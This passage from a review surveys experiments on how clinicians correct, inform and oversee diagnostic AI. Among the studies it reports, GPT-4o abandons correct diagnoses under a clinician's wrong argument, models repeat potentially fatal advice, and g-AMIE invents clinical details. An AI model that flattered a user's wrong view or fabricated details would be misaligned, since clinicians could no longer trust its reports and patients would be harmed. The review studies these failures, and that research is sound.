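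A wrong correction changes the model's other findings just as a right one does. If Ruth did have pneumonia and the clinician missed it, the model would wrongly lower the probability of fluid as well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that human corrections are not always right and that their method does not yet account for a user's uncertainty.

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, reach a similar result without assuming a normal distribution. They train a small extra network that revises the remaining concepts after each correction and keeps every value the person has entered. On the bird photographs, the model needed about 16 corrections instead of 24 to reach its best accuracy of 93.9%.

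Both methods would probably work less well on patients than on birds. In the bird dataset, every bird of a species has the same recorded concepts, so a few true answers reveal most of the others, but patients with the same disease differ much more. Realignment improved the concept predictions far less on photographs of celebrities, which had only eight rather noisy concepts.

### Black boxes and incomplete lists of concepts

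A hospital may already have an accurate network that wasn't built to use concepts. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) proposes a way to correct such a network. The method first trains a probe, a simple model that predicts concepts from the network's internal activity. When a doctor enters a finding, the method looks for a small change to that activity that makes the probe's prediction match the finding. The rest of the network then uses the changed activity to produce a new diagnosis.

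On chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, an ordinary network barely responded to true findings entered this way. The researchers then retrained its later layers on cases with known findings, rewarding correct answers after a correction. The retrained network responded well and outperformed a concept bottleneck model. However, its task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the findings were specific abnormalities, such as a fracture, so telling the network that one was present almost answered the question by definition. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use a doctor's findings, but it gives little evidence of how much they would help with a harder diagnosis.

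A list of concepts rarely contains everything relevant to a diagnosis. Developers can add a side channel, a set of unnamed variables that carry further information from the image to f. This usually improves accuracy, but f may rely on the side channel so heavily that correcting the concepts no longer affects its prediction.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this trade-off by keeping only 22 of the bird dataset's 112 concepts. Without corrections, accuracy was 49% for a stochastic concept bottleneck model and 68% for their version, which adds 20 unnamed variables. These variables share a normal distribution with the concepts, so correcting a concept can update them too. During training, the researchers also penalised wrong answers that the model gave after receiving the true concepts. With all 22 concepts corrected,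 accuracy exceeded 90%.

Marcou and colleagues then increased the number of unnamed variables to 500. Without the extra penalty, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts the computer corrected, but with it, corrections worked about as well as before. They therefore follow earlier work in distinguishing harmful leakage from benign leakage, which adds information about the diagnosis without blocking corrections.

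A doctor could not tell these two models apart by looking at the list of concepts. She could correct a concept in either one, but in one of them the correction would barely change the prediction. A side channel also cannot supply information missing from the input, such as Ruth's mottled skin.

### A benchmark with fallible corrections

In most of these simulations, every correction is accurate. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which they could also control the corrector's mistakes. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by features such as foot shape. Because the researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, they knew which concepts mattered and could trace each failure to its cause.

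The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model with all seven relevant concepts. The simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time. A network without concepts classified 88% of the robots correctly.

| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect corrections | Simulated expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
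| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% |

Perfect corrections made the model much more accurate than the network without concepts, and a single correction produced nearly all of the gain. The expert's first correction also improved accuracy, but further corrections reversed part of that improvement. After the expert corrected every uncertain concept, the expert and the model together were less accurate than the network without concepts.

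The likely reason is that the model read some findings more accurately than others. It did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees. An expert who is right 80% of the time improves on chance but will lower the accuracy of a reading that is already right 95% of the time. A clinician who reviews every finding may therefore do worse than one who checks only the finding the model reads badly.

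Average accuracy also doesn't show which findings a corrector gets wrong. The researchers replaced the expert with a language model that was also right about 80% of the time but could only guess about the knees. The expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model achieved only 11%. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about the knees, their results switched too.

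#### A missing concept

The researchers next gave the model a list of concepts that people might have written after seeing a limited sample of robots. The list described six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had other types. Even after every listed concept was corrected perfectly, the model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. For a robot with unfamiliar feet, the true answer to every question about feet was no, and the model had no way to record whether the feet were pointed or flat.

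Three more elaborate designs, which passed extra image information to the final prediction, did not beat the network without concepts either. One of them did encode the missing foot shape. A separate program could recover the shape from the model's internal values with 99% accuracy, but only after training on robots with the unfamiliar feet. The model itself had learned from familiar feet and could not use the information.

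#### Automatically labelled concepts

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so some developers use an image-and-text model instead. In the benchmark, corrections lowered accuracy when the labels were produced this way. The standard model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing between two types, after the computer replaced all uncertain concepts with their reference labels.

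To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's concept scores to yes or no, in effect "correcting" the model with its own answers. This changed no answer, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on leakage in the exact scores, which any correction erased. One design lost almost no accuracy, but it hardly gained any either, and it required corrections on only about 5% of the robots. The researchers saw the same fall in accuracy on two real datasets.

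A developer can test, without involving clinicians, whether a model gets worse when it receives its own rounded answers. If it does, a clinician who merely agrees with the model will make its diagnosis less reliable.

#### A plausible constraint

The benchmark also tested a sign constraint, one way for experts to build their knowledge into a model. Having knees was evidence against one type of robot. But an expert might reasonably have prevented the model from using knees this way, because both types can have them and the model could not detect them. With the constraint, knees had no effect on the model's predictions.

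Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one because it no longer used a reading that was pure noise. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate. A developer who tested both models without corrections would choose the constrained one and lose most of the benefit of expert corrections.

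The percentages apply to robots that follow a simple rule, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that these figures may overestimate performance on real data. The causes they identify are more likely to apply to medical models, which can also detect one finding poorly, have a sign missing from their list, or produce scores that contain more information than their labels suggest.

### Brain tumours followed over time

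Some diagnoses depend on how a measurement changes between visits, so correcting one measurement can affect the later calculations that depend on it. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) presents a concept bottleneck model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model compares two MRI scans of the same patient and classifies the response to treatment as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progression.

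The model estimates the tumour's volume on each scan. Fixed formulas then calculate the percentage change and compare it with the thresholds in RANO 2.0, the standard clinical criteria. For example, a 40% increase in volume or a new tumour counts as progression. A small neural network makes the final classification from these results. If someone corrects a volume, the formulas update the percentage change and everything that depends on it.

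The researchers used 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and weights the four categories equally, however rare they are. TRACE scored 0.48 without corrections, while the best published network without concepts scored 0.62. The researchers then replaced between one and eight concepts with their reference values. The average score was 0.58 when they began with the concepts that improved the predictions most, and 0.39 when they chose concepts at random. With more than two random corrections, the model did worse than with none.

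Tarek and colleagues explain that correcting only some of a set of linked measurements can make them inconsistent. Suppose a tumour grows from 20 to 22 cubic centimetres, and the model underestimates both volumes by half, at 10 and 11. It still calculates the correct growth of 10%, which counts as stable disease. If a doctor now corrects only the second volume, the tumour appears to have grown by 120%, from 10 to 22, and the model classifies this as progression. Her correction is accurate, but it removes only one of two errors that had cancelled each other out.

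A doctor can avoid this by correcting both volumes or neither, if the screen shows her how they are linked. In one patient, the model reported a complete response although the tumour had progressed. Correcting two volumes, one from each scan, changed the model's answer to progression.

The score of 0.58 is probably too optimistic, because the researchers ranked the concepts by how much each improved predictions within the same group of patients. A clinician would not know that order in advance. The reference volumes also came from software that outlines tumours automatically, so these corrections did not represent a radiologist's measurements.

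Even true measurements would not have been enough to determine the category. When the researchers applied the RANO thresholds directly to the reference values, the score was only 0.35, and the rule missed 41% of the cases that experts had classified as progression. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the experts also considered steroid treatment, clinical deterioration and disease that is hard to measure, and much of this information was not in the scans.

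### Learning when to ask about a finding

The robot and tumour examples both suggest that a person should correct only some findings. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose which ones to hand over. For each concept, and again for the final diagnosis, the model can either answer or defer to a person. This applies the general rule for deferral to single findings as well as whole cases.

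Training aims to minimise a total loss. Each wrong answer by the model adds one point. Each question it hands to a person adds a fixed penalty for the person's time, plus one point if the person gets it wrong. Training can't minimise this total directly, so the researchers use a smoother substitute and prove that minimising it also minimises the total under certain conditions. One condition is that developers train the parts separately, which also helps to prevent leakage.

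In the robot benchmark, the model is wrong about the knees half the time, so its expected loss on them is 0.5. The expert is wrong 20% of the time, so the expected loss from asking is 0.2 plus the penalty for asking. Asking is worthwhile if that penalty is below 0.3. For a concept that the model reads correctly 95% of the time, the model's expected loss is 0.05, so asking this expert would not be worthwhile even with no penalty. A system trained with this loss should therefore ask about the knees and little else.

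Pugnana and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 photographs of animals and vehicles that real people had categorized. They simulated people's answers about the concepts, and these answers were always correct. The concepts alone could not distinguish a deer from a cat, so the system sometimes needed a person to choose the category too. With no penalty for asking, the system classified 98% of the photographs correctly and left the final decision to a person for about 18% of them. Accuracy was 91% for a version that could ask only about concepts and 92% for one that could ask only about the category. When the penalty for asking was high, accuracy fell to 83%, about the same as for a model that never asked.

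The results were less encouraging for the bird photographs, where the simulated people made mistakes about the concepts at rates based on how unsure the original annotators had been. Once asking carried a noticeable penalty, a system that could ask about concepts identified the species no more accurately than one that couldn't. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that handing concepts over to people brought no advantage when those people could be wrong about them. About 95% of the concept values were already right, which left little for an imperfect helper to improve.

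Corrections could still help in individual cases. In one photograph of a sparrow, grass partly hid the bird's underparts, and its back was barely visible. The system asked about only five of the 112 concepts. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but the five answers together changed the prediction to the correct species.

A person's answers may not be worth the effort of giving them, even if they are all correct. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this with a second task, in which a model checked handwritten Sudoku grids against 27 rules and handed over any grid it was too uncertain about. When the images were blurred, the model could decide 59% of the grids alone. If a person checked up to three rules on each remaining grid, the model could decide 71%, which saved 67% of the work after subtracting the person's checks. If the person checked every rule on those grids, the model could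 decide 89%, but the work saved was still 67% because the extra checking took as much effort as it saved.

Deferring single findings also needs more data than deferring whole cases, because the hospital must record a clinician's own answer for every finding. The loss Pugnana and colleagues used counts all mistakes equally, so missing Ruth's pneumonia would count as much as wrongly reporting a harmless old scar on her lung.

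## Experiments in which people correct or inform the model

Unlike the computer in these simulations, a clinician isn't given the correct values. She has to notice that a finding is wrong, take the trouble to change it and get the new value right, and then the model has to use it well. Few experiments have tested this with people, and even fewer with clinicians.

### Doctors correcting skin findings

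Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten photographs of either malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model displayed its diagnosis and its scores for 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each finding had a slider that ran from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and moving it updated the model's diagnosis at once. The doctors then gave their own diagnosis, which could differ from the model's.

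Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes across about 32 of the 120 diagnoses. In 48 of the changes, the doctor moved a finding's slider once, to a value close to 0 or 1, which the researchers count as correcting an error. The other 45 look more like exploration, because the doctor moved the slider only part of the way or moved it several times.

The changes mostly brought the findings closer to the dataset's labels, but they did not improve the model's diagnoses. After one to three changes, its accuracy mostly stayed near its original level or fell. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The doctors who used the sliders were correct on 78.6% of the photographs, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

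Furby and colleagues suggest that the doctors and the model relied on different findings. Correcting "scale" will not change the model's diagnosis if the model gives that finding little weight. The 22 findings also came from a dataset that covers many skin diseases, so some may be of little use in distinguishing melanoma from keratosis.

With seven people in one group and five in the other, the study is too small to show that the sliders are useless. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 12. The doctors also chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because every doctor saw the model's diagnosis, the study can't show how well they would have done without it. The model correctly diagnosed 88% of its test images but only 70% of the ten in the study, so seeing its diagnoses may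 even have made the doctors less accurate.

The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 82% of the time when they didn't use the sliders and 66% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues think this shows that the sliders helped doctors trust the model about as much as they should. But doctors are most likely to use a slider when they already doubt the diagnosis, and that alone would produce the difference.

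In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Some had a model that read the cards almost perfectly, and others had a weaker one trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Among people who had the weaker model and the sliders but no heat maps, those who used the sliders chose the best move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't. With the accurate model, the figures were 84% and 87%. The groups were small, and across the whole study the effect of using the sliders was not statistically significant. The pattern is still plausible, because people can easily recognize the cards themselves.

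### Fraudulent emails and two kinds of sparrow

A much larger study included the comparison groups that the dermatology study lacked. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) recruited lay people online and analysed the answers of 705. One group of 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the other 342 people judged which of two species of sparrow a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight of them, and received no feedback.

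Each participant had one of four levels of support. At the highest level, participants could switch each of six features on or off and see how the model's answer changed. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and features they could change | 83% | 83% |

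With emails, all three kinds of support were better than none, and the differences between them could be due to chance. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw the features did significantly better than the unaided group, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the model's answer.

Seeing the features helped some people reject the model's wrong answers. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the features but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

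People with the controls were more likely to change features that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. On the sparrow photographs, they changed 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones. Their answers were correct for 88% of the photographs on which they changed a feature and 79% of the rest. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong features and 9% of the right ones, and changing a feature made no difference to their accuracy.

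The kind of feature probably explains much of this contrast. People have to use judgement to decide whether an email puts the reader under "time pressure", but they can easily see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, particularly since the researchers had picked photographs in which all six features were clearly visible.

#### People who never used the controls

About a third of the people who had the controls never used them (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, the group's accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, which was just significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). Excluding them did not change the result for emails.

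This comparison favours the controls, because it removes the less engaged people from one group and keeps them in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, since excluding the same kind of people made no difference with emails. Their argument is reasonable but not strong, because extra effort may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph.

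A fairer estimate includes the people who could change the features but didn't. With sparrows, people who could change the features scored about one percentage point higher than people who could only see them. If the option had no effect on those who ignored it, the 65% who used it gained about 1.5 points on average. With about 86 people in each group, a difference that small is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement over unaided judgement came from seeing the model's answer and its features, and little came from being able to change the features.

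The sparrow study also excluded 209 of its 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Two-thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. If the people who remained in that group were unusually careful, the study understates how much the model helped.

#### From lay people to clinicians

Bogani and colleagues conclude that the controls are most likely to help when people find the task hard, can identify the features easily and actually use the controls. Many clinical tasks don't meet the first or second condition. The dermatology doctors were already confident that they could diagnose skin disease from images. Radiologists often disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, so judging Ruth's X-ray is probably closer to judging "time pressure" in an email than to spotting a striped chest.

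Other differences could help or hinder clinicians. They have years of training in recognising findings, and a patient's welfare gives them a better reason to look closely than the £5 bonus the researchers offered the most accurate participants. But a doctor on a busy ward may use the controls even less often than a paid participant with ten photographs to classify.

### Why people's corrections achieve less than a computer's

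Recent simulations with medical images continue to show gains from corrections. *NeRD* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses skin lesions through written findings. When a computer replaced wrong findings with true ones, the system's accuracy rose from 81% to 86%, and a standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy rose from 79% to 83%. However, the computer stepped in only when both the diagnosis and at least one finding were wrong, so it could never spoil a correct diagnosis. The dermatology doctors, by contrast, had no way of knowing which of the model's diagnoses were wrong.

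*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar simulation with cancer images. Replacing every wrong finding raised the ranking score by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper calls this an oracle analysis because it assumes somebody already knows which findings are wrong.

The sparrow experiment gives an idea of how much that knowledge is worth. Let w be the share of features that the model gets wrong. If people change 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones, their changes remove more errors than they add only when

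0.33 × w > 0.05 × (1 − w)

which means that w must be above 13%. At the rates for emails, w must be above 29%. The dermatology model got about 9% of its findings wrong on its test set, so people who corrected it no more selectively than this would have made its findings slightly worse. The true break-even points are probably a little lower, because some participants were only exploring and may have changed a feature back. The doctors did improve the findings, so they must have chosen better. But as a model's readings become more accurate, a person has to be increasingly selective to do any good.

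The participants in these experiments also had only the same photograph or email as the model, and the dermatology doctors had no patient history. The experiments therefore measured how well people can reread the model's evidence, as Ruth's clinician does when she looks at the X-ray again. They did not measure what people can add from evidence the model lacks, such as the mottled skin the clinician sees, for which the model has no slider.

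### Editing a written remark

Some newer systems let a clinician add such facts in ordinary words. *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (Pandey, Jawade and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRACLE, a model that estimates the probability that a patient will have at least one of ten complications after lung cancer surgery.

MIRACLE starts with 17 clinical facts, such as the patient's age and smoking history, and 113 measurements from a chest scan. A language model reads the clinical facts alongside a reference text that the researchers compiled with surgeons and cancer specialists, and writes a remark about what raises or lowers this patient's risk. Another program converts the remark into a list of 768 numbers. Two small neural networks do the same for the clinical facts and the scan, and the system adds up the three lists with fixed weights:

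combined = 0.5 × clinical facts + 0.25 × scan + 0.25 × remark

A final network turns the combined list into a probability. If the surgeon thinks the remark is wrong or incomplete, she can rewrite it, and the system converts the new text into numbers and recalculates the risk.

Pandey and colleagues did not test whether surgeons' edits improve the predictions. Instead, surgeons predicted which of 200 test patients would have complications, using only the clinical facts, and wrote down their reasons. A panel of surgeons compared the language model's remarks with those reasons and judged some better and some worse. At a false-alarm rate of about 20%, the surgeons identified 45% of the patients who had complications, while three versions of MIRACLE identified between 71% and 74%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that used no remarks, also identified 74%.

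The researchers could have run a first test with material they already had, by replacing the language model's remarks with the surgeons' own reasons and checking whether the predictions improved.

Such edits may not work well. During training, the language model wrote every remark from the clinical facts, so the remarks never contained reliable information from outside the record, and the final network could not learn how much weight to give a new fact. When Ruth's clinician enters the shivering, the model multiplies the odds by 3, a number anyone can check. If a surgeon adds a sentence to MIRACLE's remark, some of the 768 numbers change, but the design doesn't guarantee that the risk will even move in the right direction. And if the surgeon corrects a clinical fact only in the remark, MIRACLE still uses the old value in its other calculations.

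### Giving a language model the clinician's reasoning

A clinician can describe her reasoning to a general-purpose language model and ask for a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined how the clinician's reasoning changes the model's answer. The study used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

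Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then repeated the task after reading a clinician's own list of both, with instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. The researchers used the published cases to write an expert version of the clinician's list, which included the correct diagnosis, and a misleading version, which omitted it and recommended steps an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

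The expert version made all 21 configurations more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The misleading version made them less likely to, by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost the most, at 29.8 points, while some configurations of Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

The two averages do not fairly measure whether clinicians' input does more good than harm. The expert list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues say they cannot separate copying from better reasoning. The misleading list only left out the answer, and a clinician who argues for a particular wrong diagnosis may do more harm.

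The models also repeated harmful advice. Clinicians had rated each misleading step by the worst harm it might cause. The researchers ran every case 20 times and counted how many of these steps appeared in the models' recommendations. The table gives averages across the 21 configurations.

| Potential harm of the step | Appeared in at least one of 20 runs | Appeared in more than half of the runs |
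|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 22% |
| Moderate | 55% | 23% |
| Severe | 41% | 10% |
| Death | 32% | 5% |

A model might have recommended some of these steps unprompted, so the figures may not reflect the clinician's influence alone. That influence also varied widely across models. The misleading list raised GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps by 34 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most half a point.

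The last column of the table also suggests that a hospital could remove most of the potentially fatal advice by running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appear in most of the answers. About 73% of the helpful steps from the expert lists would remain.

A simpler safeguard was to add a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. In one configuration of GPT-5, the misleading list had reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis from 76% to 65%. The added sentence reversed this loss, and the model still benefited from expert lists, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Adding the sentence is roughly like entering a finding in a Bayesian network with only 70% certainty, except that nobody can see how much weight the language model then gives to the clinician's opinion.

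#### Arguing with the model

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician challenge the model's choice of diagnosis. GPT-4o changed its answer every time it was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also changed its answer 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting changed its answer in response to only about 6% of the arguments for a wrong diagnosis, but also to only 26% of the arguments for the correct one.

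Models may defer to a clinician's status as well as to her argument. *ROUNDS* (2026) describes experiments in which seven language models received a wrong diagnosis after seeing all the evidence in a case. On a set of dermatology cases, their final accuracy averaged 34% when the advice appeared to come from a clinician and 61% when it appeared to come from a lay person. Differences in wording may explain much of this gap. In a check on one model that changed only the description of the source, accuracy was 65% for the clinician and 72% for the lay person.

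#### Second opinions in a randomized trial

Real clinicians' reasoning can steer a model in the same way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues report on 70 doctors who worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first, while others entered their own diagnoses before seeing it. In both groups, the AI's instructions were to analyse the case independently and then compare its conclusions with the doctor's.

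The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with only conventional resources. The AI alone scored about 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score. After consulting the AI, the doctors who went first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lower in 8%.

In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the AI had been shown them, and in 3% of the cases where it hadn't. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation counts her own opinion twice. She can avoid this by asking for the AI's opinion before giving her own, although it may then sway her.

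### Doctors who review and edit an AI's diagnosis

In another arrangement, a doctor checks the AI's diagnosis and plan before they reach the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. During the interview, g-AMIE must not give the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. Afterwards it writes a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising doctor reads these alongside the transcript, edits them and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

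The researchers used 60 invented cases played by actors. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions and wrote the same documents. The supervising doctors did not know whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. Other doctors then rated the results.

g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 82% of the cases, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The raters also preferred the final result after supervision when g-AMIE had done the first part of the work. But they judged the supervising doctor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and thought that the message to the patient had not received the right edits in 43%.

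Raters judged that the supervising doctors' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. The same doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of the early-career doctors' cases and 17% of the other human group's. Their edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better.

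Part of the explanation is that when the first diagnosis is right in 82% of cases, an editor has many more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one than to fix an error, as in the robot benchmark.

The design of the experiment also limited what the supervising doctors could contribute. They worked only from the transcript and the note and couldn't question or examine the patient. Vedadi and colleagues add that the doctors had no training in this kind of review, and that they and the raters may have had different ideas of what a good note should contain. Some edits had value that the diagnosis ratings did not measure. In particular, the doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up.

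Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. This figure is approximate because the two studies had different designs. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier. The supervising doctors found the work demanding.

Google has since tested live supervision, an earlier version of this idea, with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care visit, while a doctor watched every conversation over a video link to keep the patient safe. This is a sensible precaution in a first trial, but it occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, so it doesn't save the time that reviewing the conversation afterwards would.

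### Ranked lists and uncalibrated probabilities

None of these studies showed that its system produced a calibrated probability, either before or after a person intervened. The skin and sparrow models calculate a score internally but showed people only a category. The language models, including g-AMIE, listed diagnoses in order of likelihood. MIRACLE gives a probability, and Pandey and colleagues describe its uncertainty estimates as calibrated, but they report only how well it ranks patients and how many complications it detects. Its probabilities may well be miscalibrated, since 23% of patients in the training data had complications, compared with 54% in the test data. Its training method also gives extra weight to difficult cases, which can distort probabilities.

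Clinicians need a probability to apply a decision threshold. If a language model only lists sepsis second among Ruth's possible diagnoses, her clinician can't tell whether the probability of sepsis is above the hospital's 25% threshold.

A model that is well calibrated at first may also become miscalibrated once clinicians edit its inputs. Among the 100 patients who resemble Ruth, the clinician suspects sepsis in 30, and the right probability for those 30 is 40%, not 20%. Suppose the clinician records this suspicion in a written remark, as MIRACLE allows, and the model raises their probability only to 22%. All 30 stay below the threshold, so the system raises no alert for the 12 who have sepsis. If the model instead raises their probability to 60%, the system raises alerts, but the predicted risk is much too high. The hospital can detect either error only if it keeps the predictions from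 before and after each edit and compares both with the patients' outcomes.

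## Experiments on whether clinicians notice a wrong prediction

Before a clinician can correct or override a prediction, she has to suspect that it is wrong. If Ruth's doctor trusts the 20% on the screen, she may never recheck Ruth's skin. But if she doubts every prediction, she will also reject good ones. Researchers study both errors by giving clinicians advice, some of which the researchers know is wrong, and counting how often the clinicians follow it.

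### Two errors behind one accuracy figure

A clinician can follow wrong advice, often because of automation bias, or reject correct advice. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question about the same 100 patients, with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
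| Clinician B | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Clinician C | 76 | 10 | 86 |

Clinician A follows all the advice of a model that is right 80% of the time, while clinician B ignores it and relies on her own judgement, which is also right 80% of the time. They are equally accurate, but A should doubt the model more and B should trust it more. Clinician C does better than either because she is more likely to reject the model's advice when it is wrong than when it is right.

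A study's average accuracy can hide how much clinicians' performance depends on whether the AI's advice is correct. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, 45 eye doctors graded 120 photographs of the back of the eye, first alone and then, at least a week later, with advice from an AI. Their overall accuracy rose from 48% to 60%. But with the advice, they were right 64% of the time when it was correct and 48% of the time when the researchers had made it wrong.

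### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An AI system that has worked well for months may start to fail because of a technical fault or a change in the patients. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

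According to the instructions, the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

In the first block of ten, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI itself. In the two middle blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people without its help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 58% of the time. Only two answers were possible, so they must have followed the AI's advice in the other 42% of cases.

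Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned the falling reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it.

The early decline would have been hard to spot. The procedure did not include feedback on the answers, so a participant's main clue was how often she disagreed with the AI. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on her own, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it about 2.6 times in the first ten recordings, 4.4 times in the next ten, five times in the third ten and eight times in the last. The change from 2.6 to 4.4 could easily be chance, but eight disagreements in ten should worry her.

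The stated accuracy of 96% may explain why many participants kept following the AI. If this doctor believes that figure, then whenever she and the AI disagree, she should think she has only a 14% chance of being right. Following the AI is therefore sensible in any single case, but she is wrong to keep believing the 96% figure as the disagreements accumulate.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that some participants may have thought their own performance was getting worse, rather than the AI's. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly across the four blocks, but participants' confidence in them had dropped by the third block. Trust in the AI dropped clearly only by the fourth.

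#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a popular safeguard against automation bias. In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first, although the researchers had expected judging first to help. The result shows no sign of a benefit, but it is only weak evidence of harm, because with 24 people in each group the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points.

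The participants who judged first also gave final answers that were less accurate than their initial ones. In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The safeguard is meant to make people form an independent opinion, and these participants did so but then abandoned it.

The trial is a limited model of a real malfunction because few systems would go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be harder to notice. All participants went through the blocks in the same order. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which of the two produced the result there.

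### Learning from outcomes that contradict the AI

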